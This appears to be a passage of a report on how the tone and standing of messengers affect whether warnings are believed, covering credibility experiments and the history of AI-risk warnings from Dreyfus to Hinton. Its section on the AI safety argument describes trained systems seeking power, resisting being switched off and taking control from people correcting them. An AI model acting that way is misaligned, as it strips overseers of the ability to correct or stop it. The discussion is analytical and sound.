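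In a simplified version, there are 50 people, and each tonne of fuel that anyone burns costs every one of them a dollar. A selfish person deciding whether to burn another tonne counts only their own dollar. The expert counts all 50, and so wants each person to act as though the private cost were $50. If people believed whatever they heard, the expert would exaggerate fiftyfold, and they know it. If they divided the expert's figure by 50 to correct for this, the expert would do best to multiply by 50 again. In the end they learn nothing from the figure and fall back on what they believed before.

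In this situation the expert's good intentions cause the distrust. A larger group makes it worse, because each added member widens the gap between one person's interest and everybody's. Colo (2022) found that no information gets through when there are many contributors or when the damage is mild. In the newest version, *Communication Failure*, Colo and Pommey (2026) propose this as one reason why decades of climate reports have not made people more concerned.

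The model proves that such a failure is possible, but not that it explains any particular case. Colo's expert can exaggerate without penalty, whereas the climate panel had to publicly withdraw its false claim about Himalayan glaciers. Real audiences also care somewhat about other people. The ozone case does fit the model, since governments acted fairly quickly to protect the ozone layer and only a few companies made the chemicals that damaged it. But those companies were also developing substitutes, which may matter more.

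If Colo is right about some audiences, a gentler tone will not win them over, because they distrust the expert's aims rather than manner. They would not have to trust the expert if they had evidence they could test themselves, such as Markopolos offered about Madoff.

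## Experiments on tone, advocacy and credibility, 1951 to 2026

An experiment can show how people respond to the same warning from different messengers, which no historical case can do. Researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same text and change only the name at the bottom, or keep the name and change the tone. They usually measure how competent or honest the messenger seems to readers, and sometimes also whether readers change their minds. A reader may think less of a messenger and still accept the warning, so a lower rating of the messenger doesn't show that the reader discounted the warning.

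### Oppenheimer and *Pravda*

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked students on a history course at Yale University to rate the trustworthiness of a long list of writers and publications. Five days later, one of the two psychologists guest-lectured to the class and handed out booklets of four short articles, each with its supposed source at the end. Some students read an article attributed to a source that most of the class trusted, and others read the same article attributed to one that most distrusted. In the article on whether an atomic submarine could yet be built, the trusted source was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94 per cent rated trustworthy, and the distrusted one was *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1 per cent rated trustworthy.

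The results cover the 61 students who came to all three sessions. They read 244 articles between them. The net change is the percentage of cases in which a student moved towards the article's view, minus the percentage in which the student moved away from it.

| Topic | Trusted source | Net change | Distrusted source | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling antihistamines without prescription | A medical journal | 22.6% | A popular picture magazine | 13.3% |
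| Atomic submarines | Oppenheimer | 36.0% | *Pravda* | 0.0% |
| Blame for the steel shortage | A government planning bulletin | 22.9% | A right-wing columnist | −3.8% |
| The future of cinemas | *Fortune* magazine | 12.9% | A film-gossip columnist | 16.7% |
| All topics | | 23.0% | | 6.6% |

The students learned about as much from either kind of source, answering 84 per cent of factual questions correctly after reading a trusted one and 82 per cent after a distrusted one. They understood *Pravda*'s argument but did not accept it. Each row rests on only about 25 to 36 readings per source, so the gossip columnist's small lead over *Fortune* may be chance. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name helped the argument or *Pravda*'s hurt it.

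Four weeks later the gap had gone. Net opinion change had fallen by 10.7 points to about 12 per cent for the trusted sources, and risen by 7.4 points to about 14 per cent for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss called the late gain a "sleeper effect". They suggested that people remember the argument but stop connecting it with its source.

The sleeper effect, in which a distrusted source's message becomes more persuasive over time, would help unpopular messengers, but it proved hard to reproduce. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, ran the experiment seven times with a total of 656 people and never found it. The trusted source's advantage did shrink with time, at least among people who had not prepared to argue back. Greenwald and other psychologists later produced a sleeper effect in the 1980s, mainly when readers learned the source only after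 reading the argument. That condition rarely holds for ministers, who nearly always know from the start who is speaking.

### Scientists who take sides

Scientists who watched James Hansen speak out worried that a trusted expert loses credibility by campaigning. John Kotcher had seen the pressure against advocacy during four years as a communications officer at the National Academy of Sciences. He and his colleagues at George Mason University tested whether the worry was justified on more than 1,200 Americans. They wrote six Facebook posts for a fictional meteorologist, Dr David Wilson, according to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union.

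The mildest post reported that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. Others described the risks of climate change, set out the pros and cons of several policies, or called for action in general terms. Of the last two, one called for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations and the other for more nuclear power stations. Wilson's credibility fell only after the call for nuclear power, and only slightly.

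The results don't fit well with the conclusion in the publisher's summary, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), that Americans object when a scientist backs a specific policy. Wilson's call for limits on coal was equally specific and did not hurt his credibility. Kotcher's team thought that the issue mattered more than the act of advocating, which fits the results better but rests on only one unpopular policy. The experiment varied the message but not the messenger, since all six posts came from Wilson.

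Getting arrested at a coal protest is a much stronger form of advocacy than posting on Facebook. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, came closer to testing it. They gave 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens took part, in another an environmental scientist called Dr Alex Fraser endorsed the protest, and in a third he joined it.

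The study used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On trust in environmental scientists in general, the data fitted "no effect" about 38 times better than "some effect", which is strong evidence. On trust in Fraser himself, the figure was under 2, which is very weak evidence either way, although average trust was higher when he joined in. Readers were no more opposed to drilling when Fraser was involved, and they gave no more of a possible $100 prize to environmental groups.

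Everyone who rated Fraser had read that he at least supported the protest, so this result offers campaigning scientists only limited reassurance. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, pointed out that the design had no scientist who stayed out of activism, and included one in their own studies. Their first study showed 491 Americans profiles of two researchers, a climate researcher who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and another who gave public lectures and interviews. In their second, with 636 people, the activist had been arrested for blocking trains, while the other scientist only taught and did research.

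In both studies, readers thought the activist scientist slightly less competent and more hypocritical. In the second, the activism also lowered trust in the scientist's whole field. The researchers planned the second study using an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from the first. With an effect that size, if 100 readers each compared the two scientists, roughly 56 would prefer the non-activist and 44 the activist.

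The rallies may not explain all of even this small effect. In the first study, the lecturer claimed to speak "as a neutral expert", while the activist admitted to seeing little divide between research and politics, so readers may have reacted to that admission. Each reader also saw both profiles in succession, which made the difference hard to miss. The activist was no less persuasive than the lecturer, although readers thought the activist was less competent.

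In a Dutch experiment, readers found a climate scientist slightly more credible when he advocated action. For *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists* (2026), van Sebille, Weel and colleagues had 996 people read a text about replacing garden paving with plants, attributed to the fictional Professor Ben van Weel. Half read a neutral version, and half read one in which he told everyone to get rid of their tiles and mentioned that he had removed his own. The advocate was rated higher mostly because he seemed more sensitive, but average ratings in every group fell between 5.1 and 5.3 out of 7.

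Garden plants are among the least controversial climate topics, but readers who worried little about the climate still tended to rate the advocate a little below the neutral professor, while readers who worried a lot rated him above. The advocating text was presumably meant to encourage people with gardens to replace their paving, but it did not make them feel more inclined to do so.

### Whose side the audience is on

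Scientists lose much more credibility by showing party loyalty than by campaigning on climate. In *Politicized Scientists*, a working paper from the University of Warwick, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024) found that 44 per cent of some 98,000 American academics on Twitter had taken a side on at least one of five divisive issues between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. They also built profiles of imaginary academics from real posts and had 1,700 Americans rate them. Strongly Republican scientists were rated 39 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Democratic scientists 11 per cent less. Moderate Republicans lost 9 per cent and moderate Democrats 7 per cent. The main results were the same in a second sample of 2,000 people.

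These averages combine different responses from Democrats and Republicans. Democrats trusted neutral and Democratic scientists about equally and trusted Republican ones less. Republicans preferred moderately Republican scientists, and lost more confidence in Democratic scientists than in the most conservative ones. Readers also gave more credit to senior scientists and to those at highly ranked universities, which is some support for the idea that outsiders start at a disadvantage. But political leaning affected the ratings more than anything else in the profiles.

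*When research is me-search* describes an experiment in which readers learned whether a researcher studying veganism had a personal stake in it. On average, the stake did not affect trust, because it raised trust among readers who liked veganism and lowered it among those who did not. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports that learning of this slightly lowered Trump supporters' belief that American scientists in general were well informed and unbiased, but hardly changed Biden supporters' views.

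If this holds outside surveys, a complaint about a messenger's partisanship or self-interest partly reflects whether the listener already disagreed. This probably applies to officials too. Byrnes, for example, disliked Szilard's manner and also rejected everything Szilard wanted.

### Aggressive, gushing and humble language

Few of these experiments tested abrasive manner, the trait that people most often blame in the historical cases. The psychologists Lars König and Regina Jucks did so in 2019. Participants watched a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language and was described as either a scientist or a lobbyist. They found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible. Calling him a lobbyist lowered trust in him but not the credibility of his information.

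Positive language can backfire too. *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility* reports an experiment in which people read health advice on an internet forum, written in either positive or neutral language. Readers of the positive version thought the writer more manipulative and less sincere, and believed the health claims less. Whether the writer was a scientist or a lobbyist made no significant difference, perhaps because only one sentence at the top of the post mentioned it. Together, the two experiments suggest that lay readers trust a plain tone most, and that a strong tone in either direction makes them suspect the writer is trying to manipulate them.

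Expressing certainty is closer to presenting oneself as a prophet. *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information* describes an experiment by Elisabeth Mayweg-Paus and Regina Jucks in which readers accepted health information more readily, and thought about it more deeply, when the article hedged, for example by calling two things "presumably similar" instead of "similar". In 2024 Jonah Koetke, Karina Schumann and colleagues published five studies, with 2,034 participants, of intellectual humility, the willingness to admit that one may be wrong. People trusted a scientist described as intellectually humble more than one described as lacking humility, and they believed the humble scientist's research more.

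This is the best experimental support for the view that Semmelweis or Hansen would have done better by claiming less. But being described as humble by someone else is easier than sounding humble while warning of a disaster. Such experiments also can't measure one drawback of hedging. Their participants had to read the cautious article, whereas a busy official may not notice a cautious warning at all, as Meyer and his colleagues found in foreign-policy reports.

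Researchers have studied road blockades, another abrasive tactic, more than insults. In Dablander and colleagues' experiment, readers supported the activists much less when the protest was a blockade than when it was a march, but the readers' views on oil drilling did not change. A messenger can therefore annoy people without turning them against the cause. However, the 2026 paper *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* reports that the wider evidence is mixed. Some studies it reviews found that disruption reduced support for climate policies, and others found no harm or even a gain.

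*Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* compared survey answers from before and after climate strikes and acts of civil disobedience in Germany. The share of people worried about climate change rose by 1.2 percentage points in the following 14 days. About 81 per cent of Germans were already worried in 2015, which left little room for a rise. The comparison shows that protest as a whole did not put people off, but it cannot show whether politer protesters would have achieved more.

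### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI messages have multiplied since 2025, partly because campaigners disagree about how to warn people. Most vary the message but not the messenger. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), published by the IZA institute in Bonn, is the exception, though it concerns AI's effect on the environment rather than the risk of catastrophe. In the experiment, 2,142 Americans received either no text, a text about how AI saves energy, or one about how much energy it uses. Each text came from either a scientist or a news outlet.

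Readers then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (bad) to 100 (good). People who had read nothing averaged 8.5. The favourable text raised the score by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and 20.7 when it came from the news. The unfavourable text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from the news. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many answers, about a preference for refrigerators with AI.

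Messengers may still matter in debates about AI. Brodeur and colleagues compared a scientist with a news outlet that reports scientists' findings. Both are respectable sources, so there was little difference in trust for readers to act on. Hovland and Weiss found a large effect because hardly anyone in the class trusted *Pravda*. Brodeur and colleagues did not make the kind of comparison that would bear on AI safety, such as one between a calm professor and a self-taught prophet with the same argument.

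Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others headlines about present harms such as bias and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports that the catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

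*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether people see AI differently when articles describe it in human terms, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do". Of its 815 American participants, 97 instead read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", made up of excerpts from three articles on catastrophic AI risks. These readers came away with a much lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe.

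The evidence on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI, the central fear in the AI safety debate, was inconclusive. The result on testing is weaker than it looks because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may account for some of the change. The result on society is more secure because they repeated that question word for word. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference in the other four groups. An article's content mattered more than this choice of words, but the researchers did not try an angry or arrogant version.

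*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Most of the researchers came from organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about human extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most groups.

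Researchers who ranked 18 messages against each other concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. A ranking cannot show that, because one message must come last even if all 18 would move people. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and the Doomsday packet both changed minds. Each theme also had only three messages, so one odd message about a chatbot therapist lowered the score of the mental-health theme, which was otherwise about average. Nobody in the test signed a petition or wrote to a politician. In the same team's focus groups, people who worried about their jobs seldom saw this as a reason for political action.

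The only one of these studies with a live messenger took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He then faced counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and took questions from the audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) matched the survey answers that 89 people, about half the audience, gave before and after the event.

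Respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40 to 60 per cent band to the 60 to 80 per cent band. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 did not change. Their responses differed greatly by familiarity with the subject. Nine of the 15 people who knew a little about it moved up and none moved down. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

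So a messenger with a very alarming message did not put this audience off. But the audience had chosen to hear a talk with that title, and half of them already put the risk at about even odds or higher. The event had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Soares also helped write the study of his own talk. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the social pressure. They suggest that the experts may have been better placed to weigh the counterarguments, but ten people are too few to tell.

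None of the five AI studies compared a warning that sounded certain with a hedged version of the same warning. That comparison is the most important test of the claim that AI safety's messengers sound too much like prophets.

### Panels, ministers and rivals

Most participants in these studies came from online panels. Dablander and colleagues paid theirs a dollar for about five minutes. Ministers, regulators, professors and rivals rejected the historical warnings, and there is no simple way to infer their decisions from a panel's ratings.

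Experts can check some of the evidence. The other climate scientists who attacked Hansen's certainty in 1989 had arguments about natural variation, whereas a panel member reading about Dr Fraser could judge the claim only by its source. Experiments may therefore exaggerate how much style matters to a messenger's professional peers. They may be a better guide to how politicians respond, since politicians often depend on the source as much as other lay readers do.

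Participants in these experiments also have to read what researchers give them, and Hovland and Weiss warned that their results held only for such a "captive audience". An official can decline a meeting or leave a report unopened, so style may do most of its harm before the official hears or reads the warning. Alabrese and colleagues have some evidence for this from 135 journalists, the closest group in these studies to professional gatekeepers. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones, and were 40 per cent less likely to want their opinion pieces in a newsletter. The sample leaned to the left, and the penalty for Democratic scientists was too small to distinguish from zero. Conservative journalists were about as biased in the other direction.

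Reputations in the historical cases also built up over years and often reached people at second hand. Arthur Levitt, for example, had formed his view of Brooksley Born from other people's descriptions. An invented scientist in a single article has no such history. A difference of 0.15 standard deviations after one reading could grow with every retelling or fade within a month, as the gap between Oppenheimer and *Pravda* did. None of these studies followed people for longer than a few weeks.

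Above all, the participants had nothing to lose. Nobody who rated Dr Fraser would have to close an oil field if he was right, whereas Johann Klein could not believe Semmelweis without accepting that his own teaching had killed his patients. None of these studies varied how much the reader stood to lose by believing the warning, and that was the clearest difference between 1939, when officials in Washington listened to Szilard, and 1945, when Byrnes sent him away.

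## Warnings about AI and their critics, 1965 to 2024

AI researchers in the 1960s had a great deal to lose by believing Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, which had one of the leading AI laboratories. He told them that their promises were inflated and their method was a dead end. He was warning only of wasted money and self-deception, not deaths. But he was an outsider, and he mocked the researchers from his first long paper onwards, so the timing test can't rule out his manner as a reason his warning failed, as it can for Semmelweis.

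### Dreyfus and the alchemists

Some of Dreyfus's students also studied with Marvin Minsky, who ran MIT's AI laboratory. According to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), they told Dreyfus that AI researchers were about to solve the problems of perception and understanding that he was teaching. He doubted it and explained why in a 1964 talk at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then published his argument.

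*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with four predictions that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, had made in 1957. Simon had said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had helped to write, in 35 moves. Another authority had praised a geometry program for finding a proof supposedly missed by the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years, but Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had announced it in about AD 300.

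Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. The programs applied explicit rules to explicit facts, whereas people make a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. A program that has to settle every meaning in advance can go in a circle. To judge whether a chess piece is in danger, for example, it must consider factors such as a possible forced mate, and to judge those it must already know which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus wrote that "the boundary is near" and concluded that digital computers could handle draughts and simple logic, would make only limited progress in chess and harder mathematics, and could not master ordinary language.

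His criticism was rude. He wrote of "intellectual smog" and compared the researchers' output to a mythical beast that secretes the fog it needs to breathe. He said their continued optimism bordered on "self-delusion" and likened them to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from dirt and then spent centuries trying to make gold from lead.

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky, was at least as rude in return. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) wrote that Dreyfus knew nothing about the technical issues, and that Papert's "maiden Aunt Agatha" held the same conclusions just as firmly. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and Papert had arranged for him to play a new MIT program, which won easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

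Papert had two strong arguments as well. He said that Dreyfus treated the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. He also complained that Dreyfus judged all possible digital computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a million times the capacity might do.

### Would a polite Dreyfus have done better?

Dreyfus recalled that colleagues in AI "dared not be seen having lunch with me". Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating with him in public. Simon told Dreyfus that people bitten by his "sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back. Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed many of the people involved for her history of AI, thought Dreyfus's derision had "estranged anyone he might have enlightened". Daniel Crevier, another historian of the field, thought researchers might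 have acted on Dreyfus's better points much earlier if he had been less aggressive.

These are some of the clearest statements in any of this report's cases that a messenger's manner did harm, and some come from people who thought he was partly right. Crevier's claim is still doubtful, because Dreyfus gave researchers almost nothing to act on. He said that real progress would have to wait for an entirely different sort of computer, and a researcher who accepted this would have had to give up most of the work. McCorduck herself concluded that the field later dealt with its difficulties piecemeal and owed nothing to Dreyfus.

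The philosopher Bernard Williams, who had no laboratory to protect, also rejected much of the argument when he reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*, for The New York Review of Books. Dreyfus had listed human abilities that he thought computers lacked, such as telling the essential from the inessential. Williams replied that solving a hard problem simply is telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this only repeats that they cannot solve the problem, without explaining why. He also thought the AI researchers' boasts that Dreyfus "tirelessly rehearses" were out of date, because researchers had become more cautious.

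In machine translation, much the same warning that AI researchers rejected from Dreyfus succeeded when it came from insiders. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field almost from its beginning, wrote that its early progress had created an "illusion" that a working system was close. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that machine translation was slower and more expensive than human translation, and the US government cut most of its funding for the research. But the committee was advising the people who paid for that research, and they stood to save money by believing the committee.

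### What held up

Dreyfus was right about the timetable. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. According to Science 85, many researchers had moved towards Dreyfus's view by the early 1980s but still complained of his "hectoring tone". John McCarthy, who had given artificial intelligence its name, called the account of the history by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart "approximately correct as far as it goes" in *Reply to Dreyfus's* (McCarthy, 1986), though he added that he had always expected AI to be difficult.

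Later advances in AI made the rest of the argument outdated. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) said that rule-based AI had failed to produce general intelligence, and few people would now disagree. He welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, as evidence that intelligence did not need such rules. But he expected them to fail too, because they would not generalise as people do. He told a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to find tanks hidden among trees but had actually learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day.

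Networks still make mistakes like that, but they have passed the limits Dreyfus predicted, and Papert was right to ask about computers a million times larger. Networks run on the digital computers Dreyfus thought unsuitable, and they translate between languages and beat the best players of go. Wollowski (2024), in *Alchemy and AI*, judged that they outperformed people in three of the four areas where Dreyfus had seen stagnation, all except problem solving. Two years later an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, as The Decoder reported in May 2026.

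Shakeri (2026), a data scientist who shares much of Dreyfus's philosophy, grants in *The Metaphysics We Train* that history proved Dreyfus "partially wrong on the engineering." Shakeri asks instead what a machine is doing when it performs a task. That may be a good question, but it is no longer a forecast that anyone can check.

Dreyfus told Science 85 that scientists were misleading the public by predicting that machines would soon outsmart people and become hard to control. The next generation of warnings was about that possibility.

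### The argument for AI safety

AI safety is the study and advocacy of ways to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control. The argument about control starts from how engineers make these systems. They train a modern AI system rather than write it line by line, automatically adjusting billions of numbers until it does well at its tasks, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it is aiming at. A system trained to succeed behaves as if it wants things, as a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. Its aims may differ from those its makers intended, just as evolution favoured people who survived and had children but left them craving ice cream. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and if nobody can switch the system off. This matters little while people are more capable than the system. But companies are trying to build systems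 that can out-think everyone, and such a system might take control from the people trying to correct it, or even kill them, without any malice.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, takes the danger from AI seriously but thinks nobody can be confident about it. He points out that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could stop it, test the results and make changes. He adds that a rogue system would face billions of people and perhaps many other AI systems, and that companies might use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Pessimists reply that a method tested on systems too weak to kill everyone may fail on the first one that could. Much of the dispute is about whether safety methods will carry over from weaker systems to stronger ones, and how people argue doesn't help to settle that.

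The idea that AI could be dangerous predates its most famous advocates. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that we had better be sure a machine's purpose is the one we really want. Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program Dreyfus admired, replied that machines could only carry out the intentions of their programmers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines could be the last invention people need to make, if it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Wiener and Good were both eminent, but governments did nothing, which is unsurprising given the machines of the time.

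### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not attend high school or university. In 2000, aged 20, he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its original aim was to bring about superhuman AI, and it later turned to making such AI safe. He wrote hundreds of online essays on reasoning and AI, many of them on the forum LessWrong, and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. He was sure of himself and often impatient with academics. He is an outsider who speaks as a prophet. Clarke and Eddy included him among their possible Cassandras in 2017.

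Nick Bostrom was a professor at Oxford with a doctorate in philosophy. His *Superintelligence* (2014), published by Oxford University Press, makes a similar case and draws on Yudkowsky's work. He wrote in the preface, "Many of the points made in this book are probably wrong."

Bostrom's reception was better outside the field. The book became a bestseller, Bill Gates recommended it, and Elon Musk wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Many AI researchers were unmoved. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was objecting to how remote the danger seemed, which he would have done with either messenger. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, answered that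 people were in effect already planning to move to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, two-thirds said it was more than 25 years away and a quarter said it would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see a threat. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, replied that he had not asked whether it was a threat, and that a danger 30 years away could still deserve work now.

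Academic standing seems to have won Bostrom readers and donors, but not the support of machine-learning researchers. The comparison is rough because neither man had built AI systems, and engineers may have regarded both as outsiders.

Some influential people did listen to Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, a donor to his institute, met the founders of the AI company DeepMind through one of its conferences and became an early investor. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people at most things). Yudkowsky had persuaded some ambitious people that such machines were possible, and they concluded that they should build them even though he was urging caution. A politer style would not obviously have prevented that.

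### "Death with dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". Kraus calls the post ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or "even try very hard", and that survival was "unattainable". He proposed that people instead try to improve the odds of survival, however poor, and counted each doubling of those odds as one unit of dignity. Raising them from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would count the same as raising them from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5.

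Yudkowsky meant the post partly as practical advice. He was telling people who felt desperate not to lie, and not to adopt cheerful assumptions merely because the alternative looked hopeless. Some readers said the post made them decide to work on alignment. Others, including some who agreed with him about the danger, feared it would demoralise people and put off outsiders. The post is still associated with him, and Kraus opened a sceptical review of his 2025 book with it.

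Yudkowsky's article in Time on 29 March 2023 did more to shape his reputation. It responded to an open letter, released that week, in which more than 1,000 people, including Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Yudkowsky thought this far too little. He wrote that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under present conditions was that everyone on Earth would die, and that governments should shut down all large training runs by international agreement. He argued that they should be willing to destroy any large computing cluster built by a country outside the agreement in an air strike, even at some risk of war.

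The next day a Fox News reporter read the line about everyone dying to the White House press secretary and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the room laughed. In June the investor Marc Andreessen called the movement an apocalyptic cult whose demands extended to air strikes and nuclear war. Yudkowsky told such critics that he was describing how states enforce treaties, not calling for private violence. That is a fair reading of the article, but he had placed its most alarming sentence prominently.

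By this time critics commonly called people like him "doomers", a usually hostile label for those who think AI catastrophe is likely. Ng and Etzioni had dismissed the danger years before either text appeared, so "death with dignity" and the mention of air strikes can't have caused that dismissal, though they may have made it easier to keep dismissing him.

### Hinton and the one-sentence statement

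Geoffrey Hinton was a leading figure in the field he warned about. He had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, when few people believed in them, and in 2018 he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. On 1 May 2023 The New York Times reported that he had left Google, aged 75, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he had changed his mind.

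One of his reasons was that thousands of copies of a neural network can each learn from different data and then combine what they learned by sharing the changes to their weights. People have to pass on knowledge in words, which is much slower.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a small non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

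The sentence contained no forecast, explanation or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Leo Szilard had found something similar in 1945, when the milder version of his petition drew more signatures. The sentence was also easy to sign, especially for company heads, because it was too short to commit them to anything.

### What changed and what did not

The response to the statement was very different from the laughter at the White House in March. Newspapers around the world reported it on their front pages. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual address to the European Parliament. In November the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".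 Britain and the United States set up institutes to test advanced models.

LeCun, who had won the same award as Hinton and Bengio and had similar credentials, responded that most AI researchers met such "prophecies of doom" by putting their heads in their hands. Journalists began asking researchers for their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In December 2024 Hinton put his at 10 to 20 per cent within 30 years, while LeCun thought the danger less likely than an asteroid strike. Readers couldn't settle the question by deferring to eminence, because equally eminent scientists gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand or more.

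Critics had called Yudkowsky's fears science fiction by an amateur. Hinton was clearly not an amateur, but several critics now suspected a commercial motive behind the warnings. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential paper on the harms of language models, had already complained in March that "fearmongering and AI hype" drew attention away from present harms. In October Ng accused large technology companies of stoking fear of extinction to bring about regulation that would hold back smaller competitors. Hinton replied that this theory did not fit his own case, since he had left Google in order to speak freely.

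Ng's charge has some force against the company heads, who had products to sell and competitors to hold back, but little against Hinton or Bengio. Hoes and Gilardi later tested the complaint that warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms, and found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about those harms.

### Hinton or ChatGPT?

OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, five months before Hinton spoke out, and it soon had an estimated 100 million users. Most of the rise in attention may therefore have come from ChatGPT. The physicist Stephen Hawking had said in 2014 that full AI could end the human race, and thousands of researchers had signed a letter on AI safety in 2015. They were as eminent as Hinton's co-signatories and made headlines, but no government convened a summit.

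The order of events in 2023 supports the same reading. The call for a pause and Time's article by Yudkowsky came before Hinton's resignation, as did most of the planning for the White House meeting with AI company heads on 4 May, three days after Hinton's interview appeared. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in August 2023, but the surveys are too far apart to separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the scientists' warnings.

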